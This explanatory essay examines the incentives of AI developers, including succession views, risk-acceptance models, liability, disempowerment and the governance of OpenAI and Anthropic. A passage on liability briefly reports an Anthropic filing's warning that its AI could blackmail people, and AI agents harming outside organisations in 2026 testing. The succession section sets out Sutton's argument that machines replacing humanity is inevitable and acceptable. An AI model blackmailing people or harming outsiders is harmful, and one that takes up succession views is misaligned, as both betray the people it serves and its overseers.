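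That survey had no question about whether the most careful people should lead AI development, but this belief has helped create at least three competing developers. DeepMind's founders agreed to join Google on the conditions that nobody would use their work for espionage or defence, and that an ethics board would oversee it as they came closer to AGI. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, was happy that the founders were among the people most likely to succeed, because they recognised some of the problems. Musk and Altman nevertheless started OpenAI because they didn't trust Google with AGI, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to be even more careful.

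The belief is also hard for a company's own staff to disprove. They can conclude from an accident at a rival that the world needs them to lead the field, and from the absence of accidents that their care is working.

### Machines as successors

A few people in AI think it would be acceptable, or even good, for machines to succeed humanity. The best-known is Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist. He shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. In a 2023 talk in Shanghai, he said that people should embrace succession and prepare for it rather than resist it.

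In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that no single authority runs the world, so nobody can decide for everyone to stop. He said that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession is inevitable and suggested that people could choose to see the machines as their offspring and take pride in them.

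Critics can dispute each step. Countries have restricted human cloning and weapons tests without a world government. The most intelligent people don't usually rule their countries. And even if succession were inevitable, that wouldn't make it good, just as the certainty of death doesn't make it wrong to postpone it. Hinton told The New Yorker in 2015 that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. This is close to Sutton's last premise, but Hinton treated it as a reason for fear.

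Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly holds a view like Sutton's. In *Life 3.0* (2017) the physicist Max Tegmark describes Page arguing with Musk at a party in Napa Valley. Page defended digital life as a natural and desirable next step in evolution, and called Musk a "speciesist" for preferring humans. Musk has often repeated the story and gives it as a reason for starting OpenAI. His biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, while the *New York Times* puts it in 2015. Page has said little about it in public, so the accounts come mostly from people who disagree with him.

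Nobody knows how many AI researchers would accept humanity being replaced by AI. In 2023 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who worries about extinction, estimated that more than 5 percent of the AI professionals he had discussed the subject with thought human extinction from AI would be morally acceptable, and that about another 5 percent had argued it would be good. His estimate came from remembered conversations, not a survey, and people with unusual views may have been more eager to discuss the subject with him. No frontier developer says its purpose is to replace humanity with AI.

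Even if few people would be content for machines to replace humans, it matters who they are. Most disagreements between developers and the public could shrink if both sides learned more about the risks or if companies had to pay for the damage they caused. But safety tests will not resolve this disagreement, because these people want a different outcome from most of the public.

### Who joins, who leaves and who stays to argue

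People choose where to work partly based on what they believe, so a company's staff can agree with its plans without anyone pressuring them to. Suppose, with invented figures, that five equally capable researchers put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent, an average of about 15 percent. If the two most worried refuse to join an AI company, the average among the three who join is about 5 percent. If the researcher who estimates 10 percent then resigns, the average inside the company falls to 3 percent, even though everyone has been honest and nobody has changed their mind.

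Oppenheimer may have overlooked the people who refused to join or who left when he testified that he didn't think anybody had opposed making the atomic bomb. The physicist Lise Meitner had refused to work on it, and another physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project in late 1944 after learning that Germany wasn't close to a bomb. Their absence made the scientists at the laboratory look more united than physicists as a whole were.

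Selection at AI companies is complicated by people who join because they are worried about AI. A researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 40 percent may go to Anthropic to reduce it. The people missing from these companies are therefore those who think building advanced AI is the wrong response to the danger, and they are not always the most worried. Many employees can talk frankly about catastrophe even when few of them think their company should close.

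Departures can make this worse. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic within weeks. OpenAI lost a senior critic, but he stayed in the industry, so his move did more to sort people between companies than to reduce the number building AI.

Employees can lose money by leaving an AI company or by criticising it afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't enforce such agreements. Employees who have doubts but need the money may stay and say little, which makes agreement inside a company look stronger than it is.

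Some employees do stay and argue. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI developers to let staff warn the public about risks without punishment. Six signed anonymously, which suggests they feared the consequences. More recently, employees of AI companies publicly called for slower AI development.

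These protests show that selection is incomplete, and that staff can sometimes change what a company does. But employees have defended their companies' interests more often than they have opposed them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Many trusted him and wanted to continue the work. His dismissal had also put at risk a planned sale of employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion.

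### How much motives matter

Most people who do difficult work have several motives at once. Brockman could have wanted a billion dollars, freedom from Musk and safe AGI, and a note about one of these aims doesn't show that he was insincere about the others. His notes matter most for decisions where the aims conflicted.

A founder's remark about money is, by itself, weak evidence of what mainly motivates them. Suppose an observer thinks a founder is equally likely to care mainly about money or mainly about the mission. Suppose also that a founder who cares mainly about money has a 90 percent chance of writing about getting rich somewhere in years of private notes, while one who cares mainly about the mission has a 60 percent chance, since most people think about money sometimes. Finding such a note should then raise the observer's estimate that the founder cares mainly about money from 50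 percent to only 60 percent.

Lawyers also choose which documents a court sees. Musk's and OpenAI's lawyers each searched for lines that damaged the other side, and had little use for hundreds of routine messages about research. The private notes of OpenAI's founders became public because Musk sued the company. Nobody has published a comparable set from the founders of Anthropic or DeepMind, so it would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI's founders are greedier or more ambitious than theirs.

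Selfish motives can produce public benefits. James Watson wrote about wanting to beat Linus Pauling to the structure of DNA, and biologists have used the result ever since. A malaria cure would help patients just as much if the researcher who found it wanted a Nobel Prize. The public has more reason to worry when a company can win fame without doing much good, for example by topping a benchmark that doesn't measure anything people need.

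Sincere motives can also cause harm. An executive who cares only about money will usually stop a practice if a fine makes it unprofitable. One who believes that only his company can be trusted with AGI may pay the fine and continue, because he thinks stopping would endanger everyone. He may also ignore public opposition with a clear conscience, since he expects people to thank him later.

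## Who gains from advanced AI and who bears the risk

People with the same values can still disagree about AI if they have different amounts to gain or lose. How much risk each person should accept depends on what they stand to gain, how good their life already is, and how long they can expect to live without AI.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works out how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. He gives death a value of 0 and measures the value of a year of life by

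u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where c is a person's consumption. The constant ū makes life better than death, and γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + ln c, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so even infinite consumption can't raise the value of a year above ū.

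Jones values a year of American life at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. Running it for another year is then worthwhile, because the 10 percent gain exceeds the expected loss of life, which is equivalent to 6 percent of a year's consumption. As people get richer, though, their lives become more valuable relative to their consumption, and they should stop running the AI once a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in it.

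When γ is 1, they reach that point after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is one in three. When γ is 2, they reach it after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the first year brings a loss of 12 percent and a gain of only 10 percent, so society should never start.

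Jones made up the 1 and 2 percent figures to show how the model works. In a second version, he calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking, so he doesn't have to guess. He also allows for the possibility that AI would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| What AI brings if it succeeds | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% yearly growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
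| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% yearly growth and doubled life expectancy | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Infinite consumption and doubled life expectancy | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies barely more risk than fast growth does. Longer lives justify far more risk, because extra years don't lose value in this model the way extra consumption does.

Jones's results are hard to apply to a real decision, partly because they depend so heavily on γ. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same kind of formula, notes that economists use γ to describe how an individual trades consumption now against consumption later, and that humanity's willingness to risk extinction may be quite different. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of people. The many people who think extinction is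 worse should accept less risk than the table shows.

Caring more about future generations can justify taking more risk with AI if AI also extends lives. With γ at 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy more of what matters. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because future people would live longer too. That figure depends on the population growing faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

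### The same values with different stakes

Everyone in Jones's model consumes the same amount and gains equally from AI. To see what happens when gains differ, take two people who both value life at their present consumption at 5. AI will either kill them or multiply their consumption by k. Going ahead is worthwhile if the chance of survival times u(k) is more than 5, so the highest acceptable chance of death is

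1 − 5 / u(k)

The table gives results for two versions of u. In the first, as when γ is 1, well-being rises without limit as consumption grows. In the second, as when γ is 2, well-being can never exceed 6.

| Consumption multiplied by | Acceptable risk if u = 5 + ln k | Acceptable risk if u = 6 − 1/k |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 12% | 9% |
| 10 | 32% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 17% |

If a release carried a 10 percent risk of killing everyone, then under either formula a customer who expected to be 10 percent better off should oppose it, while an employee whose shares would make her a thousand times richer should support it. The two are equally selfish and equally reckless, and more evidence about the risk would not make them agree if the risk stayed at 10 percent.

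One objection is that the founders of AI companies are already rich and so have more to lose. This objection is very strong under the second formula, because a founder who already consumes 1,000 times the average has a life worth 5.999 out of a maximum of 6. Even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only about 1 in 6,000, while the customer who gains 10 percent should accept roughly a hundred times as much. Even under the first formula, the founder should accept a 37 percent risk to become a thousand times richer again, compared with 58 percent for someone who starts from average consumption and gains the same multiple. Jones also expects the poor to be more willing than the rich to gamble on higher living standards.

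Money is therefore a poor explanation for why a rich founder would knowingly take a large risk with his own life. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. *How do you price the end of the world?* (Semafor, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee put it above 10 percent in September. In Jones's table, with γ at 2 or 3, only longer lives could justify risks that high.

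But these estimates cover AI from every developer, and Anthropic could remove only part of the danger by closing. Someone who thinks the total risk is 20 percent with Anthropic and 21 percent without it isn't, by his own estimate, taking on extra risk by working there. A founder may also value things that don't lose their appeal as quickly as money, such as fame, control over the technology, or curing a disease. Of these, most of the public would share only the benefits of the cure.

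### Age, patience and access to treatment

Longer life is one of the few things AI could give a billionaire that he can't already buy, but how much he should risk for it depends on his age. Bostrom gives a formula for how long to wait before launching superintelligence while safety work makes it less dangerous:

wait = (1/r) × ln[ p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. A person's yearly risk of death is m₀ before a launch and m₁ after a successful one. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the person should want a launch now. The table applies the formula to people with different life expectancies, assuming the risk falls by a tenth each year and success would give everyone about 1,400 years of life.

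| Expected years left without superintelligence | Best wait if the risk today is 20% | Best wait if the risk today is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | None |
| 20 | None | 4.3 years |
| 40 | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 4 years | 12.7 years |

The best length of time to wait also depends on how patient a person is. If the person with 40 years left values each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the best wait at a 20 percent risk rises from 8 months to about two and a half years, because centuries of extra life count for less. But an impatient person who expects life after superintelligence to be much better, and not just longer, may want it sooner because waiting postpones the better life.

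Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour moving faster still. If he is right, caution does not always protect the vulnerable. But his conclusion depends on the vulnerable getting the treatment, and his 97 percent threshold for launching now instead of never assumes that everyone does. A developer's executives could reasonably expect to be among the first treated. For someone with only a 1 in 100 chance of treatment, who would otherwise live another 40 years, the threshold falls to about 25 percent.

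People's preferences also need not depend on their own life expectancy. An old woman may prefer to delay advanced AI for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandchildren may want it sooner in the hope that it leads to a cure in time to save her. Young Americans are the most likely to expect AI to harm society, which fits the model, but they may be worried about jobs instead.

Even someone whose interests favour waiting can have good reasons to oppose a particular pause. Bostrom warns that a pause could push work towards less careful developers or military projects. If chips kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be dangerously sudden. He favours a brief pause once a system is capable of AGI, when researchers can test the system itself. He also thinks it is less dangerous for a leading developer to use up its own lead than for a government to impose a ban, which might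 never end. But a developer only a few months ahead can't wait the four years that the person with 60 years left would want.

### Who pays after a disaster

Many possible accidents would cause financial losses and some deaths without ending humanity, and the law decides who pays for those. Shareholders in a limited company can lose no more than they paid for their shares. If the company causes more damage than it can pay for, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the rest.

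Limited liability also reduces what a company will spend on precautions. Suppose a developer worth $2 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. Preventing the accident is worth up to $20 billion to everyone together, but only $2 billion to the owners, since they can't lose more than the company's value. A $5 billion precaution would therefore be well worth it for the public but a bad investment for the company.

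Insurance normally helps with this problem, because insurers charge careless companies more. But Anthropic warns in its S-1 that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for any insurer to cover, and potentially for "the insurance industry in the aggregate". CBS News quotes the company as saying that insurers may lack the expertise as well as the money. It also isn't always clear who would be liable. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports Anthropic's warning that it is unsettled how legal doctrines built around human decisions apply when an automated system causes an injury. Customers might sue Anthropic even over an agent they had set up and supervised themselves.

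AI agents already harmed outside organisations during testing in 2026, and Anthropic cites recent cybersecurity incidents in its filing as an example of what autonomous AI can do, according to Hindustan Times.

Holding developers liable for all the harm they cause wouldn't by itself give them the right incentives. If developers keep only 2.2 percent of the value they create, as Nordhaus estimated for past innovators, a product worth $100 billion to society earns its maker $2.2 billion. If the product also carries $10 billion in expected harm, society still gains $90 billion, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm wouldn't release it. Limited liability partly offsets this excessive caution, but only crudely, because it gives the most protection to developers whose accidents would be largest.

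Many shareholders also own parts of other companies. A pension fund that holds shares across the whole economy would lose far more from a $20 trillion disaster than its stake in the developer is worth, so it has good reason to want AI companies to be careful. But Anthropic's founders can outvote every other shareholder, so such a fund could do little except sell its shares.

Liability fails completely in the case of extinction, because nobody would be left to bring a claim. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says people inside the company share this concern. Investors who think the danger is too great can decline to buy the shares. People who own no shares face the same danger, but they have no such choice and no prospect of the return that investors hope to get for accepting it.

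### When nobody needs people's work

Even if AI causes no disaster, it could leave most people with less power. The AI developer Anthropic warns that AI might "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries". Two arguments from 2025 describe how this could happen without any AI system rebelling.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because companies and governments can't function without human work. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to labour. A woman can buy coffee, for example, because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody needs her work.

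If AI does people's work more cheaply, the money goes to whoever owns the AI. Companies that keep people in charge lose to competitors that put AI in charge. The winners can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes them richer. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but control less and less of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

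Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil. Some oil-rich states neglect their citizens because the government gets its money from oil instead of taxes on people's work. A government that got its money from AI would have less reason to pay for schools and hospitals. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then to replace each higher level in turn. On the Limitless Podcast, Drago added that powerful people may still care about everyone else even without an incentive to do so.

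Drago and Laine describe a future in which the people who control AI gain the power that everybody else loses, so their interests conflict with the public's. Kulveit and colleagues think those people may lose control too, because AI systems would make decisions faster than anyone could oversee them. Developers and the public would then both want to prevent this, but competition could stop any one company from acting.

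Both arguments depend on AI replacing nearly all work. If AI did nine tenths of a job, the person who did the last tenth could become far more productive and better paid, as long as there was enough of that work for everyone. Drago and Laine accept that robots are further away than AI for office work, that rules and unions could slow adoption, and that some senior jobs depend on prestige and personal relationships. The fall in hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI is consistent with the beginning of what they predict, but it doesn't show that the rest will happen.

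Losing wages also doesn't have to make people poor. In an economy that produces 100 and pays workers 60, if AI tripled output to 300 but cut workers' share to a tenth, they would earn 30. A 20 percent tax on the other 270 would raise 54. If the government gave it all to workers, they would have 84, more than they started with. This would work only if someone could make the owners of the 270 pay the tax.

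The historical evidence is mixed on whether governments neglect people they don't need. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic. Ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied a much longer period and found no such effect in general. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered oil, and it still looks after its citizens. Rich democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, whose work they no longer need, because pensioners vote. This is good evidence that people don't have to work to be looked after. But pensioners have always lived among workers who expect to retire themselves, so their example doesn't show what would happen if almost nobody worked.

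Votes matter only if the people in power respect the result. Rulers who wanted to ignore an election have so far needed the help of soldiers and police, who have sometimes refused. AI that could do the work of an army would remove this protection. Such AI would threaten democracy more directly than lost wages would, and it could arrive before AI had replaced most workers.

The slow pace of these scenarios also gives people time to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people steadily lose power. Voters who were losing their incomes might well interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues reply that by then companies would have more money to spend on politics, and governments would have more power to shape what people believe. If they are right, people have the most bargaining power now, while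 employers still need their labor and can be hurt by strikes.

### Sharing the gains

One way to protect people against losing their wages is to give them a stake in AI companies. Alaska puts part of its oil income into a public fund and pays residents a yearly dividend, and a government could do the same with AI company shares. Each person's stake would be small at first. A tenth of a company worth $2 trillion, divided among about 340 million Americans, is less than $600 each, and divided among everyone on Earth it is about $25. If AI took over most paid work, people would need the money, and the stake would be worth much more.

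People can also buy shares in AI companies, but those with the least savings, who would struggle most without a wage, can afford the fewest. Market prices already reflect the profits investors expect, so the shares work better as insurance against losing a wage than as a way to get rich. They may also provide no income for years. Anthropic, for example, doesn't expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future, according to the Los Angeles Times.

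Tax revenue could help people who own no assets. Anthropic lists AI-specific taxes among the risks to its business, Hindustan Times reports, and has committed $200 million to working with governments on how AI is changing economies. Taxing profits is familiar and fairly easy to reverse, but it mostly helps people in the country that collects the tax. A call-centre worker in Manila who lost her job to an American AI system would have no claim on American tax revenue. Companies can also move their profits to countries with lower tax rates unless governments cooperate.

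A windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is meant to reach such people. AI developers would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. A company might promise 20 percent of any annual profit above 1 percent of the world's output, or about $1.2 trillion today. If it made a profit of $3.2 trillion in a year, it would owe $400 billion, or about $50 for each person on Earth. The promise costs little today because such profits are unlikely, and executives may find it easier to give away money they don't yet have.

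The contract would be hard to enforce when the payment was due, because a company that rich could hire the best lawyers in the world and might have more influence than the government trying to enforce it. The company could also avoid reporting a profit by spending everything on more computers. A clause tied to revenue or to the company's value would be harder to avoid, though it could hurt a company that was growing fast and still losing money.

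Sharing the gains would also raise the risk people should accept. If everyone's consumption rose tenfold instead of by 10 percent, the acceptable risk in the earlier example would rise from about 2 percent to at least 15 percent. Developers who want public support for moving quickly therefore have a selfish reason to share. But when well-being can't exceed 6, no amount of money justifies a risk above 17 percent, so people who put the danger at 20 percent should refuse any payment. They might still accept the risk for a much longer life.

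Cures could do more than dividends to bring the public's interests closer to the developers'. Anthropic tells investors that AI could bring leaps in curing disease, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Once researchers know how a cure works, any number of patients can benefit from that knowledge without using it up. But patients still need someone to make the drug and sell it at a price they can afford. Effective combinations of HIV drugs reached patients in rich countries in 1996, but most Africans with HIV couldn't get them for years afterwards, and millions died.

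## Company structures meant to protect the public benefit

Directors of an ordinary company can turn down a profit to protect the public, but they usually have to argue that shareholders will benefit in the long run. OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen structures that give their decision-makers more freedom. How much these structures help the public depends on who can stop a profitable but harmful decision, what they would lose by stopping it, and how much they know about the company's work.

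### What Delaware law requires

Most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, register in Delaware. The state requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance profit against the interests of others and the company's stated purpose, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each. A court will normally accept a decision if the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and reached a result that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve.

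The duty requires directors to consider the public, but it rarely determines what they decide. A board with worrying but inconclusive test results could probably defend either releasing the model or waiting a year, because reasonable people could choose either. A board that never asked for the test results would have a harder time defending its decision.

Few people can enforce even that. SoftwareSeni's *Can AI governance survive the public markets* explains that shareholders of a listed company can sue if they own 2 percent of the company or $2 million of its stock, whichever is less. Two percent of Anthropic was worth about $26 billion after its first day of trading, so the $2 million threshold applies, which came to about 20,600 shares. A campaign group could raise the money, buy the shares and sue. But a worker who lost her job to Claude has no such right, because under the statute directors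 owe no duty to people who merely stand to gain from the public benefit. Directors who lose a case are unlikely to pay damages themselves, because since 2020 Delaware hasn't treated a failure to balance interests as bad faith unless the company's charter does.

A Delaware public benefit corporation must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served its purpose, but the state lets the company decide what counts as success rather than requiring an outside standard. Kreps, the Cornell professor, told the Associated Press that people inside Silicon Valley's echo chambers might not even ask the right questions about what benefits the public.

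Directors of a public benefit corporation have more legal protection when they want to refuse money than directors of an ordinary company do. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth, so even directors who considered him the wrong owner would have had a duty to sell. The board of a public benefit corporation could have rejected the offer, though it would also have been free to accept it.

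A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. xAI registered as one in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024. In 2020, Delaware lowered the share of shareholders' votes needed to do this from two thirds to a majority. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes there, so nobody can drop the company's status without them.

Nobody knows how courts would apply these rules to a company like Anthropic. Earlier publicly traded public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all much smaller, and a dispute about their businesses is unlikely to settle what humanity's long-term benefit requires of an AI developer.

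### OpenAI's board removes Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that could take investors' money but was controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times the original investment for the first investors, and the nonprofit would receive anything above the caps. OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

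OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits. They could fire the chief executive, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with them. He returned five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes a campaign to reinstate him by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

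One common reading of Sam Altman's return to OpenAI is that commercial interests prevailed over its mission. The *New York Times* concluded that "AI belongs to the capitalists now". This assumes that the directors who removed him were defending the mission, which is still disputed. They reportedly acted partly out of concern about safety (Fortune, 2026). But WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of these findings.

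That May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said that Altman had withheld information for years and misinformed the board about the company's safety processes. She also said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. If she is right, the board's lack of trust in Altman was also a safety concern, because part-time directors can't judge whether a model is safe if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them.

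The board may also have lost because it explained itself badly. Sutskever, who voted to remove Altman and then changed his mind, later testified that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Employees did not see the memo that weekend. They had only a vague accusation against a chief executive they knew, made by directors most of them had never met. A board that published evidence of a dangerous model might have kept more of the staff on its side, although the employees' planned share sale would still have given them a financial reason to oppose it.

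Altman's supporters can argue that his return was a useful check on four unelected board members who nearly destroyed the company. But that check came from people who stood to lose a lot of money, so it would probably also have worked against a board with a good reason to fire him.

Three of the four directors held no equity in OpenAI, so they had little to lose personally by refusing. The fourth, Sutskever, worked there and had a financial stake. But if the board had held firm, it could have lost OpenAI, because Microsoft had offered jobs to the staff, who could have continued the same research at a company with no nonprofit in charge.

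*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states responded by selling almost $1 billion of their pension funds' holdings in Unilever, according to Fortune. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling ice cream in the territories. The paper concludes that the board harmed investors and achieved the opposite of its mission.

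One ice cream brand is weak evidence about AI, and guardians would be pointless if they never cost investors anything. But the comparison shows that investors, staff and customers can often get what they want elsewhere, and legal powers don't solve that problem.

### OpenAI after October 2025

OpenAI first planned to end its nonprofit's control of the company, then dropped the plan under pressure. In October 2025 its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26 percent of the company, a stake worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and Microsoft received about 27 percent. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. It said it would start by committing $25 billion to health research and to protecting people from AI's risks.

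Investors now own ordinary shares with no ceiling on their returns. Compared with the old caps, this leaves the Foundation better off if OpenAI is moderately successful but worse off if it is extremely successful, which is the outcome the caps were meant for. For example, if the old caps had let investors take the first $1 trillion, a hypothetical figure, and OpenAI turned out to be worth $1 trillion, the Foundation would have received nothing under the old rules but would get $260 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, the Foundation would have received $9 trillion but would now get $2.6 trillion. It would receive some extra shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years, but its percentage shrinks when OpenAI sells new shares to investors.

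Besides making the company's directors consider only the mission on safety and security, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained several other conditions before they let the change go ahead:

- A safety and security committee of the Foundation can order OpenAI not to release a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and see what its directors see.
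- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors had to be people who weren't also directors of the company.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

These powers are stronger than a duty to balance, because the committee can stop a release without first winning a lawsuit. The condition about separate directors addresses the overlap between the two boards. At the time of the restructuring, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so almost all the people supervising the company were supervising themselves.

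The Foundation also has more to lose than the old nonprofit did. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion that it could have spent on medical research. Its directors might sincerely decide that avoiding a small risk wasn't worth such a loss. Jesse Fried, a law professor, thinks OpenAI's directors are no more constrained than they were before 2025.

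### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI before the crisis, chose a different structure. In 2023 they created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust should help directors balance profit and public benefit when their decisions could have effects far beyond the company.

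The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the trust exists to serve a purpose rather than particular people. Most trusts have beneficiaries, such as a dead person's children, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Under the 2023 agreement, Anthropic and groups of large, long-standing shareholders could enforce the trust, but humanity could not.

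The trustees' main power comes from a single Class T share, which pays nothing but lets them elect what Anthropic calls a majority of the board. But the Associated Press reports that the trust elects only three of the seven directors outright, while other shareholders, including the founders, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

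The trust chooses three of the seven directors, and the trustees and the committee choose the seventh together. If three directors wanted to delay a model and three wanted to release it, the seventh would decide. The trust could replace its own three directors as often as it liked without gaining a vote. Reports that say the trust has four seats are counting the seventh director, who will side with the trustees only if the committee has agreed to someone who does.

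The founders' influence over Anthropic's nominating committee depends partly on an exemption. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies where one holder has the power to elect most of the board, as the trust does at Anthropic. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee. The trust's formal majority therefore helps give an executive a say over the director on whom that majority depends.

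Anthropic's trustees can't fire Dario Amodei, and they don't run the company. An Anthropic spokesperson said so in 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. To remove him, the trustees would have to elect a majority of directors willing to do it. During OpenAI's crisis, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had advised OpenAI and talked to Anthropic about the trust's design, thought it could. If Israel was right, it is partly because the trust is weaker than OpenAI's board was. Having to act through directors would slow trustees responding to a serious danger as much as trustees making a mistake.

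Trustees receive advance notice of some important board decisions, but they can't judge from that whether a model is safe. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board's separate safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Both have run large organisations, but neither is an AI researcher, so they too depend heavily on what Anthropic's staff tell them. The outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit could help, provided they reported to the trustees as well as the executives.

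### The founders' 50.1 percent

The trust has no vote on most questions that go to shareholders. The founders decide these questions through Founder LLC, a company that owns the only Class F share. That share always carries 50.1 percent of the votes, however many new shares Anthropic sells. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so four of them can control the result. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

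Anthropic's seven founders together own only about 10 percent of the company, as The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports, and Dario Amodei owns about 2 percent. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* says Anthropic warned investors that the founders and the trust may have different interests from theirs, and that the arrangement has no direct precedent among public companies.

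The founders' control could last for decades. It starts to lapse only when there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, and even then the share remains in force for about another 450 days. After that, the trust keeps its power over the board and ordinary shareholders elect the other directors. The board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, so shareholders would need at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors they choose.

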